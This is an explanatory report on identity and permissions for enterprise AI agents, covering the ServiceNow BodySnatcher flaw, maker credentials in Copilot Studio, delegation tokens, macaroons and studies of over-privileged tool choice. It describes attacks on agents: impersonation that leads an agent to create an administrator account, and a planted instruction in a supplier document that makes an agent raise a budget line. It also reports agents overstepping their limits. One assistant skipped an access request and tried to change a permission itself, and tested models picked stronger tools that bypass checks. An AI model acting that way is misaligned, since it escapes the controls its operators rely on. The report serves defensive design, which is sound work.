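Ana's assistant works only for her, so a plugin can treat her token as the limit on each request. Companies also deploy agents that serve a whole department or workforce. A support agent, for example, might look up customers, check their bills and update tickets for anyone who asks. The software around the agent must establish who sent each message and decide whose permissions apply.

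A product can apply the right permissions but fail to verify who is asking, or the reverse. ServiceNow makes software that large companies use for help desks and internal requests. Its agents ran with the permissions of the person asking, but outsiders could pose as that person. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, can correctly identify the person asking and still apply the permissions of the employee who built the agent.

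### An email address as proof of identity

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows fixed workflows such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. Employees can use it from Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. According to AppOmni, a company that secures business software, the Slack connection authenticates to ServiceNow with a fixed secret, much like a password. A feature called auto-linking then matches the person in Slack to a ServiceNow account, and the rest of the conversation runs under that account.

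When ServiceNow introduced AI agents, it added connections that let outside agents reach its own. It used the same secret for every customer's connections, so anyone who learned the secret could send messages to any company where the connections were active. Because auto-linking required only an email address, an outsider with the secret could supply an administrator's address and be treated as that administrator, without the password or second login step the company normally required.

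AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420). A separate secret for each customer would have reduced the damage, because a leak at one company would not have exposed the others. But anyone who obtained that company's secret could still have posed as any of its employees, because the secret could only show which software had sent a message, and the email address used to identify the employee was not confidential.

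### From a false name to an administrator's account

AppOmni considered the impersonation a fairly small risk by itself. The old workflows could do little, and replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. An attacker could have sent the help desk a request in an administrator's name and hoped that someone would act on it.

The agents made the flaw critical. AppOmni found an internal workflow that could start any active agent the linked user had permission to use. Most people had believed that an agent could be reached only through channels where the company had deployed it. One example agent that ServiceNow supplied with the product could create records in any table, including those that list users and their roles. AppOmni showed that an outsider could use it to create an account with full administrator rights.

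Such an account could have accessed nearly everything the company kept in ServiceNow. AppOmni mentions Social Security numbers, health information, financial records and confidential intellectual property. It says nearly half of its Fortune 100 customers use the two affected applications, but doesn't say how many had vulnerable versions.

The agent asked for confirmation before creating each record, but it asked in the same conversation, so the attacker could agree. A request sent to the real administrator's phone would have been much harder to get past.

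ServiceNow's permission check worked correctly throughout, confirming that the administrator could create users. But applying the requester's permissions gives no protection if anyone can claim to be the requester.

### ServiceNow's response

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed it on "the majority of hosted instances" on 30 October, according to the company advisory quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. It also sent updates to partners and to customers who run the software themselves. ServiceNow rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and acknowledged that an outsider could have done whatever the impersonated user was entitled to do. MITRE's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), is dated 12 January 2026. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security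 Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reports no known exploitation.

ServiceNow replaced the shared secret and removed the example agent. AppOmni argues that these steps fix only one instance of the problem, since customers may have built their own connections with equally weak account linking, or agents with equally broad powers. It recommends requiring a second login step whenever someone links an account, which would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage even if the attacker had the secret.

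### Limiting the requester's permissions

A company can also limit what an agent does for a user whose identity is genuine. According to Chen, a ServiceNow employee, anyone who builds an agent on the platform must now choose which kind of user it runs as. The default is a "dynamic user", which has the permissions of whoever invoked the agent. The alternative is an "AI user", an account with its own fixed roles.

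ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* describes a further limit for dynamic users, called role masking. The administrator lists the roles an agent may use, and the agent gets only those that the requester also has. For example, if the requester has roles for budgets, payroll and purchasing, and the agent's list contains budgets and travel, the agent runs with only the budgets role.

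If a larger workflow calls the agent, ServiceNow filters Ana's roles through the workflow's list, then filters the remaining roles through the agent's list. Each step can only remove permissions, which is called attenuation. This doesn't hold for an agent that runs as an AI user, because it gets all of that account's roles, however few of Ana's were left. ServiceNow still checks whether the workflow may start the agent, but that check doesn't limit what the agent does afterwards.

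### When everyone borrows the maker's access

In Copilot Studio, the employee who builds an agent is called its maker. Many of the agent's tools need to log in to another service, and the maker can have them use either the end user's credentials or the maker's own. Microsoft warns that if the tools use the maker's credentials, people who use the agent may retrieve information or take actions that only the maker's account allows.

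Suppose Ana builds a finance agent and connects it to the document store with her own credentials. Leo, who has just joined the department, has access to 50 files. He asks the agent how much the company spends on the finance team, and it answers with figures from the payroll file, one of the 4,000 files Ana can open. Leo has not tricked anyone, and he may not realise that the answer came from a file he can't open. The store's log records the access as Ana's.

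A shared service account has the same effect, as with finance-summaries and the redundancy plans. The Hacker News carried an article by Wing Security, which sells monitoring for such agents, about a new employee who asks a marketing agent why customers are leaving. The agent replies with sensitive records about particular customers that he could not have opened himself. The article doesn't name the company, so the case may be only an illustration. (The next section covers tokens that name both the user and the agent.)

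Makers often have an understandable reason to lend their access. Duffy (2026), writing on a Microsoft forum, wanted colleagues to get answers from ServiceNow through an agent and thought Duffy's own read-only access was enough. The maker-credentials setting let the agent use that access to answer them. If every record Duffy can read is suitable for those colleagues, this does little harm, and the company doesn't have to give each of them access. It becomes a problem when the maker can read records that the agent's users shouldn't see, and few makers will check thousands of records to find out whether they can.

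Microsoft's security researchers report that certain tools use the maker's credentials by default, without the maker choosing them, and that makers also select these credentials for testing and leave them in place after publication. In the researchers' example, a support employee connects a help desk agent to internal customer tables, then turns off the login requirement because the agent is only for internal use. As a result, the software can no longer identify the user either.

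Simon Maxwell-Stewart, a researcher at BeyondTrust, points out in TechNadu's *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius* that maker credentials also make prompt injection more dangerous. Anyone who could get Ana's agent to read a document could use her permissions, even if only trusted colleagues could chat with the agent.

Administrators can forbid maker credentials. Microsoft previewed this control in September 2025 and made it generally available on 25 August 2026, according to a notice republished by itelio. It is off by default. Once an administrator turns it on for an environment, every tool of every agent there requires the user's own credentials. Turning it on by default would be much safer for agents that many people use, but it would have broken many existing agents.

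### Four remedies and their costs

The table shows how each of four remedies, used alone, would deal with an outsider posing as an administrator and with Leo's question. It assumes that Leo has no permission to open payroll.

| Remedy | Outsider posing as an administrator | Leo asking about payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Verified account linking | Stops the impersonation | No effect, because Leo is who he says he is |
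| Requester's permissions | No effect, because the agent gets the administrator's permissions | Stops the agent from opening payroll |
| Filtering before retrieval | No effect, because the administrator may open the data | Keeps payroll away from the model |
| Separate agents per permission level | No effect if the administrator may use the powerful agent | Works if Leo can't reach the payroll agent or its tools |

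Verified linking takes little effort relative to what it prevents. An employee who first contacts the agent from Slack logs in through the company's normal login page, with a second step, and the software remembers the link. Each connection also needs some engineering, because AppOmni warns that changing the setting in ServiceNow isn't enough and the script that links accounts must also perform the check.

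When an agent runs each request with the requester's permissions, users may have to sign in to every service it uses. They also need accounts there, which Duffy's colleagues apparently lacked. But the company doesn't have to maintain a second set of rules for the agent. In an example from Workato's *Agent Studio security*, a manager can update a Salesforce sales record through an agent, but an employee whose Salesforce role forbids the change can't.

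Filtering before retrieval suits agents that answer questions from documents. Such an agent searches a collection and adds the matching passages to the model's prompt. The filter excludes anything the requester isn't allowed to open, so the model never receives it. This is more reliable than telling the model to keep payroll files confidential, because a model can't reveal a file it hasn't received. But filtering controls only what the agent reads, so actions such as deleting a file need a separate check.

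ITWeb's *Who answers for the AI agent your team built last week?* reports that when Copilot Studio agents search SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, they return only content the person asking may open. The main work is correcting old permissions. If somebody once shared a site containing salaries with the whole company, the agent will answer any employee's questions about salaries. Employees could already have found those files, but most would never have looked.

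Separate agents are easy to explain and work well for a few distinct jobs. *Copilot Studio* (Gomez, 2026) describes a demonstration in which sales, finance and inventory agents shared an MCP server with eight tools. Copilot Studio limited the sales agent to four tools and the other agents to two each, regardless of what the model decided. But only Copilot Studio enforced these limits, and the server had no authentication, so anyone who contacted the server directly could bypass them.

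Each extra agent also needs its own access list. In an earlier post, Gomez notes that sharing a main agent doesn't share the agents connected to it. A company with one main agent, three specialists and ten groups of users might therefore have to manage 40 grants. Users also can't always be ranked from less access to more. Ana may be able to open payroll but not the redundancy plans, while a colleague has the opposite access. A company that built an agent for every combination of permissions would soon have too many to manage.

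For most shared agents, the requester's permissions are the best starting point, provided the company verifies account links and uses something like role masking to limit the permissions an agent gets from senior staff. Separate agents make more sense for a few dangerous functions, such as creating user accounts.

### Jobs that run when nobody is there

An agent that compiles a report at 2 a.m. has no user present to sign in. Microsoft warns that agents that run on a schedule or in the background will fail if an administrator blocks maker credentials. Some companies will probably keep maker credentials so that a few overnight jobs can run, and expose their daytime users' data as a result.

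Microsoft has since offered two alternatives. One, background triggers that use an end user's credentials, was due to enter public preview on 30 July 2026, according to another notice republished by itelio. These triggers suit a job that belongs to one person, such as sorting the invoices in Ana's mailbox. But her permissions must stay usable while she is away, and an instruction planted in an invoice could take effect before she notices.

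*Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive* (Moore, 2026) announced agents with their own accounts for work that belongs to the organisation. These agents can start work when triggered and continue after their makers change jobs. ServiceNow's AI user can fill the same role, but ServiceNow's *Build your agent* advises using an AI user only when the agent needs access beyond the requester's roles.

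An agent's own account needs continuing attention. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?* cautions that permissions suited to an agent's first job may become excessive as it gains new capabilities. According to ITWeb, Copilot Studio has given each new agent its own identity in Microsoft's login system since May 2026, but Microsoft provides no way to convert older agents, so customers have to rebuild them by hand.

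The agent should not use its overnight account to answer people's questions, or Leo would again be borrowing permissions he doesn't have. The overnight report also needs protection, because if the agent reads payroll and saves a summary in a folder Leo can open, he gets the figures without asking for them. The safest rule is to show a report only to people who may open every file behind it, but very few people might qualify to read a report based on 30 files.

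## Delegation tokens: naming both the user and the agent

Leo could learn payroll figures from Ana's agent because it used her credentials to answer his questions. With a delegation token, the agent acts on Leo's behalf under its own identity, and the document store can check what Leo and the agent may each open. In the tokens South proposes, one field names the user who delegated authority, and another names the agent.

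### Trading one token for another

OAuth Token Exchange, an existing standard, already provides much of this. A program gives an authorization server one token and gets back another that suits its next request. Suppose Ana asks finance-summaries to check the draft budget against two supporting files:

1. Ana logs in and allows the agent to read budget files for her. The agent receives a token that represents her.
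2. The agent sends the authorization server Ana's token and a token that proves its own identity. It also states which service it wants to contact and what it wants to do there.
3. The server checks both tokens and the company's rules about which agents may act for which people.
4. If the rules permit the request, the server issues a new token for the document store. The subject field names Ana, and the actor field names finance-summaries.
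5. The store reads both names, decides whether to open the file, and records both in its log.

The actor field is optional. If the agent sends only Ana's token, the server can issue a new one that names only her, which is impersonation again. A company that wants delegation has to configure its server to require the agent's own token.

Ana also may not know which agent she is approving in step 1, because an ordinary consent screen names the application, which can run several agents. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposes identifying the agent in the consent request and making it authenticate before the application gets a token. According to WorkOS, Ana would then see the agent's name on the screen, and the token would name her, the application and the agent.

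### Permission for one action

A token that names both the user and the agent can still grant far too much access. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes testing a company assistant that filed access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission on its own.

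Vuppala illustrates the remedy with an imaginary employee, Emily, who wants to view one dashboard. When she confirms, the system creates a record that names the agent, her account and the dashboard, and permits the agent only to request viewing access. The record can be used once and expires if unused. If Emily then urges the agent to skip the approval, the application identifies the caller as the agent and rejects the attempt. After the approver agrees, a separate service grants the access, using a credential the agent never sees.

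Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension for finer permissions, can express such a limit. finance-summaries could specify the document store, the action "read" and three particular files instead of asking for `files:read`. The store's developers have to define and enforce these descriptions, so the extension doesn't help with a service that supports only broad scopes. Emily's employer still has to decide what she may delegate because, as Vuppala also points out, neither this extension nor token exchange determines that.

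An employer can also approve connections between applications centrally, as with MCP's enterprise-managed authorization. NIST names the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant as an emerging standard for this (a JWT is a common format for signed tokens). Suppose finance-summaries needs figures from an expense service that another company runs. The agent's application asks the employer's identity provider for a signed statement, addressed to the expense service, that identifies Ana and the application. The identity provider issues the statement only if an administrator has approved that connection. The expense service's authorization server checks the statement and issues an access token.

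### A token and its narrower copy

Suppose finance-summaries passes part of Ana's task to a second agent, figure-checker, which only needs the spreadsheet behind the budget's main table. The two tokens might contain the following:

| Field | Token for finance-summaries | Token for figure-checker |
|---|---|---|
| User | Ana | Ana |
| Agent | finance-summaries | figure-checker, called by finance-summaries |
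| Audience | Document store | Document store |
| Scope | Read the draft budget, the spreadsheet and last year's budget | Read the spreadsheet |
| Expiry | 10:30 | 10:10 |

To get the narrower token, finance-summaries makes another exchange at the authorization server. The new token's actor field names figure-checker, with finance-summaries nested inside it. Under the token exchange standard, the store decides based on Ana and the current agent, and treats earlier agents as information only. A company that wants to forbid one agent from calling another therefore has to enforce the ban at the authorization server.

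The server must also check that the second token is no broader than the first, because the standard leaves that to local policy. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) proposes rules for narrowing tokens through exchange and for tying each token to the program that received it. One way to do the latter is Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which NIST recommends as a defense against token theft. The agent signs its requests with a private key, and the store checks that the key matches the token, so someone who copies only the token can't use it. But an attacker who runs code beside the agent may be able to use the key as well, so the key belongs outside the sandbox, like the credentials in Docker's proxy.

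Many older services can't read the user's or agent's name from a delegation token. South suggests putting a gateway in front of them, which checks the token and swaps it for the API key the service expects. The service's log then shows only the API key, so the gateway has to record which user and agent made each request. The API key also still grants as much access as before, and an agent that finds a copy can bypass the gateway.

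### Where the permissions overlap

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, argue that a system should check every action against the agent's own identity and the authority it received through delegation. An agent should therefore be able to do only what the user, the agent and the task all allow:

effective permission = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets. Suppose that in one library of the document store, Ana can open 400 documents, finance-summaries can open 120, and 90 are open to both. Her task needs three of those 90.

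| Rule that the store applies | Documents the agent can open | Documents it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Ana may open it | 400 | 397 |
| The agent may open it | 120 | 117 |
| Either of them may open it | 430 | 427 |
| Both of them may open it | 90 | 87 |
| Both may open it, and the token lists it | 3 | 0 |

The total of 430 is 400 plus 120, minus the 90 counted in both. Tymshare's operating system applied the "either" rule when it let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

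Using only the agent's permissions exposes fewer documents than using only Ana's, but 30 of the agent's 120 are closed to Ana, and it could tell her what they contain. Checking both sets of permissions removes those 30. It still leaves 87 documents that a planted instruction could send the agent to read, which is why the token also needs a scope cut to the task. (The next section covers how a system can work out that scope.)

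The overlap rule sometimes blocks legitimate work. If Ana could open one of the three documents but the agent couldn't, the agent would get only the other two. Ana could copy out the passage it needs, or an administrator could add the document to the 120 the agent is allowed to open. Adding it is fairly safe under the overlap rule, because the agent can open the document only when acting for someone who already has access. If the company instead lets the agent use Ana's login, the agent can again open all 400 documents.

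Each helper brings another set of permissions into the overlap, so authority can only shrink along the chain. If a payroll agent needs the payroll file, the agent coordinating it must also have permission to open the file, even if it only passes that permission on. It may be better for Ana to authorize the payroll agent directly, although she would then have another request to approve.

A token with one user field also doesn't suit an agent in a group chat. If Ana asks the agent a question, Leo, who is in the same chat, can read an answer based on documents that only Ana may open. South reports that no popular protocol supports agents shared by people with different permissions.

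### Credentials that the holder can narrow

With token exchange, an agent must contact the authorization server whenever it delegates work. South notes that this keeps control in one place and makes cancellation easier, but adds delay. Macaroons, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, let the holder add restrictions without contacting anyone.

They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a piece of text into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose the document store holds a secret key K:

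1. The store gives finance-summaries a macaroon with an identifier and the signature `s0 = HMAC(K, identifier)`.
2. The agent adds the restriction "spreadsheet only" and computes `s1 = HMAC(s0, "spreadsheet only")`.
3. It adds "before 10:10" and computes `s2 = HMAC(s1, "before 10:10")`.
4. It gives figure-checker the identifier, both restrictions and `s2`, but keeps `s0` and `s1`.
5. When figure-checker presents the macaroon, the store starts from K and repeats the calculation. If it arrives at `s2`, and the request satisfies both restrictions, the store opens the file.

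Figure-checker can add a third restriction by using `s2` as the key. It would need `s1` to remove "before 10:10", and it can't recover `s1` from `s2`. South also mentions Biscuits, a newer format that likewise lets holders add restrictions but not remove them. Biscuits use public-key signatures, so a service can check them without holding the issuer's secret.

Both formats descend from the capabilities that Hardy favored, and in both, possessing the token proves authority. But a plain macaroon doesn't identify its holder. If the store has to log figure-checker's name, the macaroon needs a restriction that requires the holder to prove its identity, and the store needs a way to check the proof.

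Zhou and Zhang describe two recent systems that adapt such credentials to agents. AIP uses signed credentials to tie delegated authority to specific calls, so permission for one call doesn't become general permission. CAPMAS uses macaroons but selects the initial scope by comparing the meaning of the task with the available permissions. The cryptography prevents later agents from widening that scope, but it can't correct an initial scope that was too broad.

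### Cancelling permission along a chain

At 10:05, Ana realises she has sent the agents to the wrong budget and cancels the task. Figure-checker's token is valid until 10:10. If the store checks every request with the authorization server, figure-checker loses access at once. But many services save time by checking only the token's signature and expiry. If the store does this, figure-checker could read many more files before the token expires.

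South calls revocation "largely unsolved" and says it is harder for tokens that agents narrow themselves. If a single store issued the macaroon, it can disable every copy by rejecting the identifier. Cancelling only figure-checker's copy would be harder because the store has no record of it. When several services accept the same credential, each must be notified of the cancellation.

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework gives identity providers a standard way to send such notices. South also suggests limiting how many operations a credential permits, so that a late notice does less harm. The limit for Ana's task might be three reads. The services would have to share the count, because three services counting separately would allow nine reads.

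Cancellation is also complicated when people share an agent. Suppose Ana and Leo have both delegated work to figure-checker. According to Zhou and Zhang, the VERA system records delegations as a graph, removes links individually, and keeps an agent available as long as at least one independent path of authorization remains. Ana's cancellation would therefore remove her link without interrupting Leo's work. To protect her files, the store must also check that the remaining path comes from Leo and apply his permissions.

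No form of revocation removes what an agent has already read. Zhou and Zhang note that a saved result can remain available after access to its source ends, and that a helper may keep working after the agent that called it has changed its plan. Ana's cancellation therefore has to stop the helper's work as well as revoke its token. South argues that if the agent itself is compromised, the company must also delete the agent's identity, because otherwise its registration and trusted connections remain.

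### Inherited or separate permissions

Supporters of inheritance want to reuse companies' existing rules about who may open what. Ibrahim and Li argue that this is more realistic because nobody can list every action an agent might take. An employee's assistant could then inherit the employee's access to documents. If Ana moves to another department and loses access to payroll, her assistant loses it the same day.

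Michael Scott, security chief at the data-security company Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that agents deserve less trust than their users. He says an agent shouldn't automatically receive all its user's permissions, because it may reach a goal in ways nobody anticipated when granting them.

Snowflake's *The Agentic Reckoning* (2026) adds that when an agent inherits all of a user's privileges, anyone who compromises the agent also compromises the user. Snowflake and Immuta both sell data access controls, but PixelLeak supports their argument. The developers had good reason to have permission to create public repositories, but their agents didn't need it.

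The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Ibrahim and Li want agents to inherit permissions but also to have their own identities, and they reject impersonation. Under the overlap rule, the agent can access at most Ana's 400 documents, and its own permissions reduce that to 90. The harder question is who chooses the agent's 120 documents and keeps the list current. If nobody does, the agent will probably get access to everything, and the overlap will be all 400 of Ana's documents. A company might reasonably accept that for a personal assistant with low-risk tasks, but an agent that reads strangers' text or serves many people needs its own limits.

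In July 2026, Microsoft took a third position, recommending that each agent have one lasting identity with a named owner, a stated purpose and minimal permissions. When a workflow needs more, the agent receives extra privileges for that workflow and loses them afterward. Microsoft advises against creating a new identity for every task because a stable one is easier to manage. It also warns that temporary access with no expiry becomes permanent in practice.

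Temporary extra privileges fit well with delegation tokens, but their reach depends on whether they are attached to the agent's role or to the token. Suppose the finance-summaries agent gets permission to edit budgets for ten minutes because Ana has asked for a correction. If the permission belongs to the agent's role, the agent can also use it in a conversation with Leo during those ten minutes. Putting the permission in a token for Ana's request prevents this. Microsoft lists both methods, but the token is safer for a shared agent.

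Microsoft also wants logs to record the agent, the role and scope it used, the resource, the action, the time and any user it acted for. Each entry should carry an identifier that links it to related entries in other systems. Many companies may be far from doing this. Snowflake asserts that most organisations don't know how many agents they run or which systems those agents can access, but it gives no figure. It does report that 96% of organisations face significant challenges in expanding their use of AI, but that statistic doesn't measure how often they confuse agents with people.

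### Unfinished standards

South's paper, published by the OpenID Foundation on 7 October 2025, concluded that OAuth already works well when one company's agent uses that company's tools while the user waits. It found gaps when agents work across organisations, continue long after the user has left, or pass tasks to other agents. It also warned that vendors might each develop their own identity system, leaving developers to connect them one by one.

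The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) works from Internet-Drafts, proposals that expire after about six months unless renewed. Dissanayaka and Senarath's draft on consent expired on 26 February 2026. A broader draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), applies existing standards to agents instead of defining new protocols. Kasselman, Lombardo and their three co-authors work at Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity and OpenAI. The July version (Kasselman, 2026) distinguishes authority that a user delegates from authority that an agent obtains for itself. The draft's official record, IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, shows that a working group has since adopted it and replaced it with its own draft. The group is now committed to working on the text, which may still change a good deal.

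Individual authors continue to submit alternatives. Kumar's draft of 30 August uses only existing token fields. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026), a draft from Alibaba, combines identity across organisations, evidence of consent and delegation through several agents. Since these drafts mostly build on OAuth, a company that adopts token exchange now is unlikely to waste its effort, even if the details change.

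NIST has concentrated on guidance. In February 2026 it began a program to promote industry-led agent standards and support research on agent security and identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. NIST also asked for evidence on securing agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Ericsson among the respondents that favored separate agent identities, and found a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Some of these companies would profit from separate agent identities, most obviously Okta, which sells identity software.

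On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with principles specifically for agents. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and record its actions in a log that the agent can't alter.

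NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten principles. It plans demonstrations and then a practice guide with example systems. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page of the NIST center that runs the project, still invites comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies must now write for AI under an executive order of September 2026.)

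### A valid token and an unwanted change

Suppose Ana lets the agent finance-summaries edit the draft budget until 10:30. A supplier's document contains planted text telling the agent to raise that supplier's budget line by 10%, and the agent does so. Ana and the agent are both allowed to edit the file, and the task requires editing it. The token is genuine, current and addressed to the right store. The log correctly records that finance-summaries changed the draft budget for Ana, but the entry would look the same if the agent had made the correction she wanted.

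The main objection to relying on delegation tokens is that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission", as a reader commented on NIST's August post. Scott raises a similar problem with data. He would ask any vendor whether its product can block an authorized agent's request for information that its task doesn't require, or only report the request afterwards.

More specific permissions answer part of the objection. A token could allow one change, such as raising the travel line from 40,000 to 42,000, and the store would refuse the supplier's 10%. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system that ties the user's approval to a standard description of an operation. A custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches. For risky operations, Vuppala wants the user to confirm with something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey.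 Such approval suits payments, deletions and changes to permissions, where Ana can check the details before she agrees. It doesn't suit a request to find and correct the mistakes in a budget, because she doesn't know every correction in advance.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol has the same problem with shopping. South explains that the user first signs a general instruction and then approves the particular purchase. For tasks the user has authorized in advance, the agent can generate that approval itself if the purchase meets the instruction's conditions. An agent allowed to buy any printer paper under $50 could therefore still buy the wrong paper.

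Delegation does help Ana repair the damage, because the log names both her and the agent, finance-summaries. She can find every change the agent made for her that morning and reverse the wrong ones.

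## Permissions cut to the task: designs and test results

A delegation token can limit an agent to the permissions its task requires, but those permissions have to be chosen first. When Ana asks the finance-summaries agent to check the draft budget, she could list the permissions herself, or a fixed company policy could supply them. A model could predict them from her request, or a trusted service outside the agent could work them out from the agent's plan. The company could also give the agent a broad set of tools and rely on it to use the least powerful one that works.

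### What agents choose for themselves

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how well agents choose between tools with different privileges. Each of their 544 scenarios gives an agent a task and six tools. Any of the six can complete the task, but three have more power than it requires. To change an employee's manager, for instance, the agent can file the standard personnel form or write directly to the employee database and skip the checks. The first call to each of the three ordinary tools returns a temporary error, such as a failed connection, and a second call succeeds. The study counts a choice as over-privileged if the agent uses a stronger tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

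Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The worst, Qwen3-8B, did it in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Developers have released stronger models since, so these rates may be out of date.

Most of the over-privileged choices followed an error. GPT-5.2 made 53, but it picked a stronger tool first in only 5 of them. It made 13 after trying one ordinary tool and 35 after trying two. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on eight models and also ran three of them without errors. Two Qwen models made over-privileged choices in 57% and 63% of scenarios with errors, but used a stronger tool in only 8% and 6% when nothing failed. The 30% figure therefore describes agents that have encountered errors, not all their work, though it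 still matters because real tools do fail.

A model can also have a low rate of over-privileged choices while leaving most tasks unfinished. In the repeat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made such choices in only 1.5% of scenarios but completed just 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, received three errors, and reported the failure instead of trying again.

Agents also overreach when nothing has failed. *FORTIS* (2026) describes models that choose a tool covering many resources instead of using a narrower one several times. Other models use a stronger tool because it offers an optional feature that the ordinary one lacks.

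General safety training doesn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to Qwen2.5-7B, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A model can learn to refuse harmful requests without learning to prefer a weaker tool for harmless ones. Training aimed at that preference worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices from 64.9% to 27.0%.

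Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tried two simpler remedies. They labelled each tool with its access type and a cost from 1 to 10, and instructed the model to use the least privilege and to retry before turning to a stronger tool. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most.

| What the model received | Used a stronger tool too early | Finished with ordinary tools only |
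|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

With labels alone, the model mostly postponed the stronger tool until each of the three ordinary ones had failed once. Even with both labels and instructions, it used a stronger tool in 39.3% of scenarios. Both are worth adding because they take almost no effort, but a company that needs to keep an agent out of the employee database has to withhold the tool that gives access to it.

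### Predicting permissions from the task

Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposed deciding before the agent starts, with three checks:

- A role ceiling lists everything that agents in a department may ever hold.
- A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
- Prohibition rules remove one permission from a dangerous pair, such as reading a database and making web requests.

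The agent receives a permission only if it is within the ceiling, the classifier predicts it, and no rule removes it.

Noyan tested the design with 600 invented office tasks from a fictional company with six departments. Each task listed which of 15 permissions it needed. He trained the classifier, RoBERTa-large, a fairly small language model, on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. He compared it with a simple statistical method based on word counts and with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples and no special training. Precision in the table is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the kinds of permission.

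| Result on 100 tasks | Word counts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an unnecessary permission | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Lacked a necessary permission | 43% | 11% | 21% |
| Precision | 0.765 | 0.842 | 0.897 |

RoBERTa-large granted fewer unneeded permissions than Haiku but withheld more that tasks needed. Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large for security, because a missing permission delays a task but gives an attacker nothing. Before the test, he decided that a model fit for real use should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and have a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any of the six settings he tried. He came closer by using a fixed list of allowed cases to decide on external email, which raised precision to 0.940 but still left 18% of tasks without a permission they needed.

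Noyan also measured how much risk each check removed, compared with giving every agent all 15 permissions. He weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, and the weights added up to 31 points. The role ceiling alone removed an average of 8.65 points, or 27.9%. The ceiling and classifier together removed 26.15 points, or 84.4%.

The gap between 27.9% and 84.4% is good evidence that a role is a poor guide to what a single task needs. But removing necessary permissions also raises the score, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. With the ceiling and classifier together, 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed. Adding the ceiling to the classifier changed the result for only two tasks, and in both it removed a necessary permission.

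The prohibition rules removed nothing further, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. When Noyan tested the rules without the classifier, they reduced the weighted ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. In Data and Analytics, the ceiling included both web requests and reading uploaded files, so a rule against the pair removed web requests from every task. This blocked 28 of 90 tasks, none of which needed to read an uploaded file. Noyan suggests applying the rule only when an agent has used one permission and tries to use the other, but he hasn't tested this.

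Some of the classifier's errors came from how the permissions were defined. At the setting Noyan recommends, the permission to read a database accounted for a quarter of all unnecessary grants. That permission covers both harmless and confidential tables, so even a better classifier couldn't grant access to only the harmless ones. The company would have to split the permission in two to allow that.

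Noyan scored predictions on harmless tasks and ran no agent, so the results don't show how many tasks an agent would have finished or how the classifier would handle a description an attacker had altered.

### Three permissions needed, four granted

Suppose Ana's role has 25 permissions. She asks the agent to compare the travel line in the draft budget with the expense records and leave a comment. The task needs three permissions: read the budget, read the expense records and comment on the budget. The classifier grants four. It correctly lets the agent read and comment on the budget, but it also lets the agent read Ana's calendar and send email outside the company, and it doesn't grant access to the expense records.

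| Grant | Total | Needed | Unneeded | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole role | 25 | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| The classifier's grant | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The same grant after Ana adds the expense records | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

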